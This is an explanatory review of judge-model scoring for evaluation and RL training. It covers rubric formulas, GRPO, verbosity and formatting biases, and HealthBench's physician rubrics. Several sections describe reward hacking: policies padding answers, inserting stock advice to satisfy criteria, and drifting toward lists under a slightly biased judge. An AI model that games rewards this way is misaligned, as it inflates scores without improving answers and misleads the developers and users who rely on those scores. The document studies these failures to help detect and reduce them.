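# Rubric-based rewards and holistic model judging: verbosity bias, formatting bias, and self-proposed versus expert rubrics

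## How a judge model's verdict becomes a score or a reward

A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's written answers. It can use holistic or rubric-based scoring. In holistic scoring, it gives one overall verdict, such as a mark from 1 to 10 or a preference between two answers. In rubric-based scoring, it uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question, and can mark each criterion yes or no.

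Developers use the resulting numbers to evaluate finished models and to train new ones. This training is called reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes answers like those with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one answer sampled from it is called a rollout.

### Why a program cannot do the scoring

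A sum or a piece of code doesn't need a judge model, because a short program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against tests. Health advice can't be checked this way. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute as Teacher* that a strong answer can take many forms, and experts can disagree about which is best. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is written by an expert or a stronger model and treated as good. These metrics would find no match between "cut down on salt" and "reduce sodium intake" because the two phrases share no words, even though they give the same advice.

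In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rejected both programs and overlap metrics for grading answers to open-ended questions, and tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in place of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The study also found several biases in the model judges.

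### One health question, judged four ways

Jayalath and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to manage mild hypertension (high blood pressure). Suppose a rollout acknowledges the user's symptoms, suggests diet and exercise, recommends seeing a healthcare provider and keeps a kind tone, but also gives a definitive diagnosis without grounds.

The simplest form of judging is a direct score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge the question and the answer and asked it to rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), with no further guidance. If the judge returns 7, the score becomes 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can't tell from the 7 whether the judge deducted three points for the unfounded diagnosis or none.

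The judge can also rate the answer against a reference. Here the reference would recommend diet, exercise and medical follow-up without offering a diagnosis, and comparing the answer with it might lower the score to 5. References can prevent basic grading mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

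In a pairwise preference, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, it might compare our rollout with a terser answer that makes no diagnosis. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. The verdict ranks the two answers but doesn't show whether either is good.

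A preference also needs to be converted into a number before it can serve as a reward. Developers can train a separate reward model on many comparisons to score single answers, or they can compare each rollout with the others for the same question and use its share of wins. Comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for four rollouts and 120 for sixteen. Win shares within a group always add up to the same total, so they cannot show whether the whole group has got better or worse. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) builds this fixed total into its analysis.

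With a rubric, the judge answers a series of narrow questions. The one that Jayalath and colleagues give for the hypertension question has five criteria:

1. acknowledges the symptoms the user described
2. suggests lifestyle changes (diet, exercise)
3. recommends consulting a healthcare provider
4. avoids a definitive diagnosis
5. has an empathetic and appropriate tone

The rollout earns a yes on every item except the fourth, so it scores 4/5, or 0.8, and the record shows which item it failed. The second and third items are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, while the fourth is an absence criterion, met by avoiding a fault. Criteria can be far more technical. One item in a rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours for a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid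 in the blood).

Rubrics are much older than language models. They come from educational assessment, where they list what examiners should look for in a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, place the move from overall judgments of language models to explicit criteria in the years up to 2023. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes an early related method, Constitutional AI, in which a model applies a written list of safety principles.

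### The weighted share of criteria met

Most rubric rewards are a weighted version of that 4/5. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $k$ the number of criteria; $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

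In their experiments, an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. A pitfall is an error to avoid, phrased so that avoiding it earns the credit. Suppose that in the hypertension rubric the lifestyle and provider items are essential, the symptoms important, the tone optional and the diagnosis a pitfall. The weights then total 3.9. The rollout with the unfounded diagnosis earns 3.0, for a score of 0.77, while one that avoided the diagnosis but sounded cold would earn 3.6, for a score of 0.92. With equal weights, both would score 0.8. Even so, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation.

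Papers differ in how they score faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a fault a negative weight, divides by the sum of the positive weights and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for an avoided fault and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. If the fourth criterion is a fault ("gives a definitive diagnosis", weight −1) and the other four each have weight +1, our rollout gets 0.75 from the clipped formula and 0.8 from the credit formula. An empty answer gets 0 from the clipped formula but 0.2 from the credit formula, because it avoids the fault.

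Nor do equal weights guarantee equal influence once the marks are more finely graded than yes and no. Some systems score a criterion by the judge's confidence: the log-probability it assigns to "Yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "No". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, split such a score into parts:

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

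Here $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the average score of answers that fail it, $\Delta_k$ is the average score gap between answers that meet it and those that fail it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the remaining noise. If the gap is 30 for "recommends a healthcare provider" and 10 for "empathetic tone", the provider item affects the total three times as much, even though both have the same weight. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as judge, the gaps averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

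Falling back on plain yes-or-no marks loses much useful information. On a dataset with known correct marks, Fan and colleagues found that totals based on confidence scores put every answer in the right order for 75.3% of groups, compared with 31.4% for totals based on yes-or-no marks. A judge that never erred would reach 100% with yes-or-no marks, because the right order was defined by the number of criteria met. The gap therefore reflects marking errors. A wrong yes moves the total by a whole criterion, which easily turns a lead into a tie.

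### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a fixed formula adds up the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the answer with the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. For this method, Gunjal and colleagues prompted the judge to weigh all the criteria holistically and give a number from 1 to 10. The judge might give the hypertension answer an 8, or a 5 if it weighs the false diagnosis heavily.

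Implicit aggregation takes less compute than explicit aggregation. For five criteria and four rollouts, it needs 4 ratings, while explicit aggregation needs 20 separate checks, though each check is a single word and so doesn't take much compute. Liu, Jin and colleagues observe in *The Rules of the Game* that implicit aggregation is also harder to inspect, because nobody can see what each criterion contributed.

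In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the rubric but still gives an overall score. The contrast "rubric versus holistic" mixes two separate questions, whether the criteria are written down and whether a formula or the judge combines them.

| Form of judging | Written criteria | What produces the number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct 1-to-10 score | None | The judge's overall rating |
| 1-to-10 score against a reference | None, though the judge has a good answer to compare with | The judge's overall rating |
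| Pairwise preference | None | A share of wins, or a reward model trained on preferences |
| Rubric, implicit aggregation | Yes | The judge's overall rating |
| Rubric, explicit aggregation | Yes | A fixed formula |

Comparing direct scoring with implicit aggregation isolates the effect of having written criteria. Comparing implicit with explicit aggregation, using the same rubric and judge, isolates the effect of the formula. If direct scoring does worse than explicit aggregation, either the written criteria or the formula could be responsible.

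### What GRPO does with the scores

Gunjal and colleagues and Jayalath and colleagues both trained their policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores each, and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

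If four rollouts have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their mean is 0.6 and their differences from it are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.08. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the version of the standard deviation that divides this sum by 4 before taking the square root, which gives about 0.141. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Software that divides the sum by 3 instead gives ±1.22 for the first and last rollouts. The update makes the first rollout more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing to it.

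If all four rollouts score 0.8, every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The usual convention, which *ExTra* (2026) spells out, is to set all the advantages to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The prompt can then affect training only through the separate penalty that many set-ups add to keep the policy close to its starting version. Rollouts with the same reward can still have different flaws. For example, with five equally weighted criteria, four rollouts that each miss a different one all score 0.8.

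Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that adds 0.1 to every answer changes no advantage. But suppose four rollouts are equally good and differ only in length, and the judge gives 0.62 to the longest, 0.60 to the middle two and 0.58 to the shortest. The advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a slight bias towards length produces the same advantages as a gap of two whole criteria. This happens because the calculation divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division enlarges advantages in groups where the rewards hardly vary, and some researchers have proposed dropping it for that reason.

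### Verbosity bias, formatting bias and reward hacking

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher when the added length doesn't improve them. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking an answer with a numbered list and inserting a reworded copy of the list before the original, so that five items became ten with no new information. A judge that rates the padded version higher has the bias.

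Formatting bias is the same kind of error, applied to layout. If the hypertension advice scores 7 as plain sentences and 8 with headings, bullets and bold type added, the extra point is formatting bias. Tone can also mislead a judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes judges that reward a confident wrong answer over a hedged one that is closer to the truth. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models.

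Reward hacking occurs when a policy, during training, raises its measured reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure, or even while lowering it. For example, a policy rewarded for "recommends consulting a healthcare provider" may learn to add that advice to every response, even when the user has just seen a doctor and is asking whether to take the prescribed medicine with food.

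Jayalath and colleagues argue that yes-or-no criteria should reduce the influence of style, since an answer can recommend lifestyle changes in any wording, length or layout. That seems right for a single criterion but is less clear for a whole list. Each additional paragraph is another chance to include something a criterion requires, so a long answer may earn points that a shorter, better-judged one does not.

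### Who writes the criteria, who marks them, and what training does

Liu and colleagues distinguish the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which applies it. Either can fail while the other is sound, so researchers who run experiments on rubrics need to say which they are testing.

Rubric criteria can be written by experts or by models. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations, which makes its rubrics expert rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had strong language models write the criteria for their main training sets from reference answers. Jayalath and colleagues also removed the outside reference. In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model merges the policy's rollouts into a pseudo-reference, a stand-in for a reference answer, and then writes criteria from it, producing a self-proposed rubric. To test whether such a rubric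 can replace a physician's, researchers have to keep the judge the same and change only the rubric.

Testing the marking requires the opposite comparison, in which several markers use one rubric. Even an excellent criterion is of little use if the judge passes answers that fail it, so the natural check is to have people mark the same answers against the same rubric.

Neither comparison captures how the policy changes in response to its scores during training. A scoring error that at first affects one answer in a hundred can become common if it raises the reward. A rubric and judge that agree well with physicians on existing answers may therefore still make a poor reward.

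## How length and formatting sway holistic judges

A holistic judge has no criteria to tie its verdict to an answer's content, so anything about the answer can affect the verdict, including length and formatting. These influences are hard to measure because longer answers are often better. For example, someone asking how to lower their blood pressure usually gets more from three paragraphs than from one line.

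People favour longer answers too. In the MT-Bench data, *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found a strong correlation between length and win rate for both the GPT-4 judge and the human annotators. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research that separates an answer's general desirability from the amount of information it contains, and that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the information. A correlation between length and score therefore doesn't prove bias. A judge that overrates length may also show no correlation if the longer answers in a collection happen to be worse, since their lower quality can offset the bias.

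To detect length bias, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality, or a statistical estimate of what the verdict would have been at equal length. Tests for formatting bias must control for length as well as quality, because answers with many headings and lists tend to be long.

### The repeated-list test

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on 23 answers containing lists, padding each answer with a reworded copy of its list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each wrongly preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so for only 2. All the judges declared a tie between identical answers, so the failures weren't due to a habit of always picking a winner.

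The added text is pure repetition, so a preference for it is hard to defend, but repetition is also the easiest kind of padding to spot. Wordy answers usually contain background, caveats and elaboration, and GPT-4's good result doesn't show that it avoids favoring longer answers of that kind.

### Estimating the verdict at equal length

Ordinary wordiness can also sway a stronger judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers, changing only how much detail they asked for. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise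 and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Some of that gap may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. To estimate the part due to length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

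Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ the baseline, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The first term represents each model's general strength, and the last allows for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so each extra word counts for less as the length gap grows.

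After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.5. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, which gives the tested model a 59% chance of winning. Setting the term to zero brings the chance back to 50%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

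The regression's length term captures both padding and useful material that takes up space, so the correction may remove deserved credit along with the bias. The correction can also be manipulated. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, an early version of the correction attributed the resulting losses to brevity and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% as its length instructions changed.

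*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) corrects Chatbot Arena's scores for layout as well as length. The Arena calculates each model's strength score from human votes, using a logistic regression known as a Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS, which ran the site, added four features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold elements and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra words matter more between short answers than between long ones.

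Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was due to length or something associated with it. Correcting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

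These votes come from people, so the coefficients don't measure a judge model's bias. But they do show that a judge that agrees with human votes may still be biased, because the voters may reward style too. LMSYS also acknowledged that length and quality may be correlated in ways the regression misses. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later added emoji and emotional tone to the features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, with the same caveat.

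### Expansion and truncation pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) again used controlled pairs, with five newer judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so even these models are now well behind the newest.

In each of 50 expansion pairs, one answer is a more elaborate rewrite of the other with no new facts. The originals average 64 words and the expanded versions 178. An unbiased judge should declare a tie or slightly prefer the original. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer text minus the share in which it picks the shorter. A judge that picks the longer text in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter in 20% and declares a tie in the rest would score +0.40.

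A judge that always favored short answers would do well on this test, so Soumik added 25 truncation pairs. Each contains a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The full answer is more complete, so a good judge should prefer it.

With a plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer text in expansion pairs (scores from +0.24 to +0.44). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned towards the shorter text (−0.12). In truncation pairs, all five models mostly preferred the complete answer. The table also gives expansion scores for two other prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one combining several changes.

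| Judge | Expansion score, plain prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step reasoning | Expansion score, combined prompt | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

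The judges at the extremes do differ. Llama's score means it chose the longer text 22 more times than the shorter one in 50 pairs. Claude chose the shorter text only 6 more times than the longer one, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity.

The pairs also have flaws. In 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, even though the longer text was the original rather than the padded version. No people rated the expansion pairs either, so we don't know whether readers would have found some of the elaboration helpful.

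Soumik concludes that Llama and the Gemini models favour length regardless of quality. The truncation pairs can't support that conclusion, because judging by length alone and judging by quality alone would both favour the complete answer. A stronger test would make the longer answer worse. RubricBench, a later benchmark, includes answer pairs with misleading length or layout for this purpose.

### A conflicting result from newer judges

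In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including models released in early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench answer pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

The two tests measure different things. Soumik's pairs vary in length while holding content roughly constant, whereas the MT-Bench pairs come from different models and vary in content as well as length. Newer models can't explain the disagreement, since all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21. Llama has the highest expansion score but a correlation of only 0.0011.

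A correlation so close to zero is also odd, because if longer MT-Bench answers tend to win with human annotators, as *InspectorRAGet* found, a judge that agreed with those annotators should show some of the same pattern. The earlier finding may describe average lengths and win rates for whole models rather than individual answers, which could explain part of the gap. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved. Their result is a good reason to doubt that verbosity bias is large in every setting, but a controlled test with the newest judges would be more convincing.

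### Better agreement without less bias

Soumik also tested whether different prompts make the judges more reliable. With one prompt, the judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Another supplied a general rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but left the overall verdict to the judge. A third method repeated the plain prompt with the answers swapped and counted a tie if the two verdicts differed. The combined prompt used all three methods.

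On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the combined prompt raised agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, and swapping the order alone raised Flash's to 68.2%. No method produced a significant gain for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

Soumik made 20 comparisons of this kind. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if none of the prompts worked. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on. The combined prompt's gains for Claude and Flash pass this stricter test, while Llama's gain and Flash's gain from swapping don't.

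In some places the paper counts Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning among the results that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in others it doesn't. The threshold for this result is about 0.0028. The p-value is below it in the main regression (0.0009) but above it in a simpler paired test (0.004).

These gains in agreement with people didn't come from reducing verbosity bias. With the combined prompt, all five judges favoured the longer text in expansion pairs, and only Gemini Pro's score was lower than with the plain prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from near neutral to +0.28. The rubric's mention of completeness and depth may lead judges to favour longer text, but GPT-4o's score rose almost as much with step-by-step reasoning and no rubric.

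The rubric by itself changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was significant. This is a weak result for written criteria, but every question used the same generic rubric, and the judge could ignore its own marks. We can therefore infer little from this result about criteria written for a particular question and combined by a formula.

The prompts also worked better on some kinds of answers than on others. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, but the combined prompt lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Part of that drop comes from swapping the order of the answers, which turns some correct verdicts into ties.

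### Formatting on its own

Researchers can isolate the effect of formatting by changing it while keeping the words the same. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that used a given feature, such as bold type, and made a second version of each without it, producing 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge should choose the version with the feature about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases, counting ties as half. The figure was 75.75% for lists and 86.75% for emojis.

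Soumik's 2025 experiments include a similar test with newer judges. Each of 50 pairs presents the same content in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, and in plain prose. Each judge received every pair in both orders. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For all five judges, this preference was larger than the position score, and for all but Llama it was also larger than the preference for longer or shorter answers.

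The judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check, Soumik and one volunteer each reviewed 30 of the pairs, and together they preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro preferred it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. But there were only two human readers, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference was also stronger for maths and factual questions than for creative writing, as we'd expect if layout sometimes helps.

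*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a larger human comparison, points to a different conclusion about lists. It tested three judge models and four reward models trained on preferences. A language model rewrote each answer to add a feature, such as list structure or extra words, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote decided which version people preferred.

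The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, their lowest rate for any feature. Length was one of the two features on which the judge models differed most from people. A model's strongest preferences are therefore not necessarily the ones that differ most from readers' preferences.

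The evidence on formatting is more limited than that on length. The measured preferences are often larger, but the human comparisons are small and give conflicting results on how much readers like structured answers. Most tests also cover only simple contrasts, such as lists against prose, and leave out tables or different amounts of markdown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a larger test set, with 500 examples for each type of bias and a control for length when testing attractive formatting.

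One early finding suggests that asking judges narrower questions may reduce formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues compared several preference datasets and found weaker formatting patterns in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately and the scores were then averaged. They suggest that separate scoring is the reason, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison can't confirm this.

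### How training enlarges a small bias

In evaluation, a judge's bias affects a fixed set of answers once. A judge that slightly favours lists may give a model a few undeserved points or leaderboard places, and researchers can estimate the effect afterwards and subtract it. In training, the biased score also determines which answers the policy writes next.

Suppose a policy uses lists in 20% of its answers, and the judge's slight preference for lists multiplies the odds of a list by 1.05 at each update. After one update, the share is still below 21%. After 60 updates, the odds have grown about nineteenfold and the policy uses lists in 82% of its answers, even though the judge and the quality of the advice have not changed.

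Formatting and length are also easier to change than content. To give better advice on blood pressure, the policy has to learn something about blood pressure, which won't help it answer a question about knee pain. A bulleted list can raise the reward a little on both. The push towards lists therefore accumulates across thousands of prompts, while the lessons about content differ from one prompt to the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, training on a policy's own answers can amplify a small preference for layout because layout is easy to exploit.

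In one set of experiments, a reward model trained on about 71,600 preference pairs, from which examples containing lists had been removed, chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding list-favouring examples equal to 0.7% of the data raised this to 77.5%. The same share of examples favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues then used reward models of this kind to train Llama-3-8B. They had the model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it toward the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. The trained models used more bold type and lists than the original, even with the reward model that was trained without added biased data and was almost neutral about lists in the paired test. Better answers may have contained more lists anyway, so the increase can't all be attributed to bias. Still, it shows that a near-neutral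 result on existing answers doesn't guarantee stable formatting in training.

Leaderboard results fit the same pattern for length. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, the largest falls in rank were among open models trained on preferences. One version of Snorkel's Mistral model, whose answers were nearly twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus, dropped eight places, while Claude rose five. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have been optimising for the benchmark, but the rankings alone aren't enough to tell whether they did so deliberately. Answers can also grow longer under rubric rewards, so replacing the holistic score doesn't necessarily remove the incentive.

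## HealthBench: physicians' criteria marked by a model

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, replaces the judge's overall score with criteria written by physicians. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. Some conversations are a single message from a patient or health professional and others run over several turns, but all end with a message that the tested model must answer.

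HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria, a little under ten per conversation, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI sorts them by theme and axis. The seven themes cover the kind of situation, such as emergency referrals or responding under uncertainty. The five axes cover the quality being assessed: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

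Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across the benchmark. These describe behaviour that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral early and clearly. The Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that earns points. A separate Hard subset contains 1,000 conversations that models handled badly.

### Scoring one conversation

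In one conversation from the Hard subset, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly. The patient has a large joint bleed. The team has given clotting factor, but the blood pressure is still dropping and the clinician isn't sure what to do. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a medical assistant, show how their product answered. It recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. They print four criteria:

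| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

HealthBench divides the points earned, including any penalties, by the total positive points available. The answer earns −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with a call for help, it would have earned 17 out of 25, or 0.68. If the call for help had come in the fifth sentence, the answer would have avoided the penalty but not earned the ten points, and would have scored 0.28. The rubric gives the emergency call far more weight than the dose, which is what we'd want here.

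The judge marks one criterion at a time, without being shown its point value. Following the HealthBench prompt, which Pombal and colleagues reprint, it gives a short explanation and then a yes or no. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, though it needn't include every example after "such as". For a negative criterion, "yes" means the fault is present, so a concise answer should get a "no" on "is overly verbose". A judge that treats "yes" as approval would mark these criteria backwards.

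Papers combine the scores in different ways. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) says that the official procedure allows a single conversation to score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print clips each conversation's score first. If two conversations score −0.12 and 0.68, the official average is 0.28. Clipping first changes −0.12 to 0, which raises the average to 0.34 and hides how bad the first answer was.

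### Do the judge's marks match physicians' marks?

These scores depend on the judge marking each criterion correctly. To test this, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians gave 60,896 labels to 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, or about two per pair. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) cites OpenAI's results of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the average physician. It also reports 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the official prompt and code.

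The scores are balanced F1, a measure of agreement on yes-or-no marks. Suppose that the judge and a physician both mark $a$ pairs as met and $d$ pairs as unmet, and disagree on $b$ pairs. Then

$$F_{\text{met}}=\frac{2a}{2a+b},\qquad F_{\text{unmet}}=\frac{2d}{2d+b},\qquad \text{balanced }F_1=\frac{F_{\text{met}}+F_{\text{unmet}}}{2}$$

Balanced F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet", so both kinds of mark count equally. If a physician marks 90 of 100 answers as meeting a criterion, a judge that marks all 100 as meeting it matches the physician 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for "met" but 0 for "unmet", so its balanced F1 is only 0.47. OpenAI's code calculates balanced F1 for each criterion and then averages the results, which keeps the most common criteria from dominating.

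The disagreement rate implied by a balanced F1 of 0.65 depends on how many answers meet the criterion. If disagreements go equally in both directions, 0.65 corresponds to disagreement on 35 pairs in 100 when half the answers meet it, and about 22 in 100 when four-fifths do. Either way, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when physicians have agreed on the criterion.

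Newer judges don't necessarily match physicians more closely. Pombal and colleagues ran the same test on five models. GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4.1, scored 0.64, and the other four ranged from 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.68 for Qwen3 235B.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results also vary by theme. It scored 0.71 on health data tasks, such as summarising notes, but only 0.45 on complex responses, a theme that covers whether an answer has the right level of detail for the question. The average physician scored 0.57 on this theme, and physicians agreed less on it than on any other. The judge's score is close to what guessing could achieve. This is a poor result for anyone hoping to control verbosity with rubrics, because a criterion against excessive detail helps only if the judge can recognise it. The estimate is rough, though, because the theme has only four criteria.

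### What physician disagreement means for an expert rubric

GPT-4.1's lead over the average physician doesn't show that it has better medical judgment. Suppose half the answers meet a criterion, and each physician departs from the majority view on a random 20% of the answers. Two physicians then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each physician 80% of the time. That judge would score higher than every physician on this test because it never departs from the majority view, even if that view were medically wrong.

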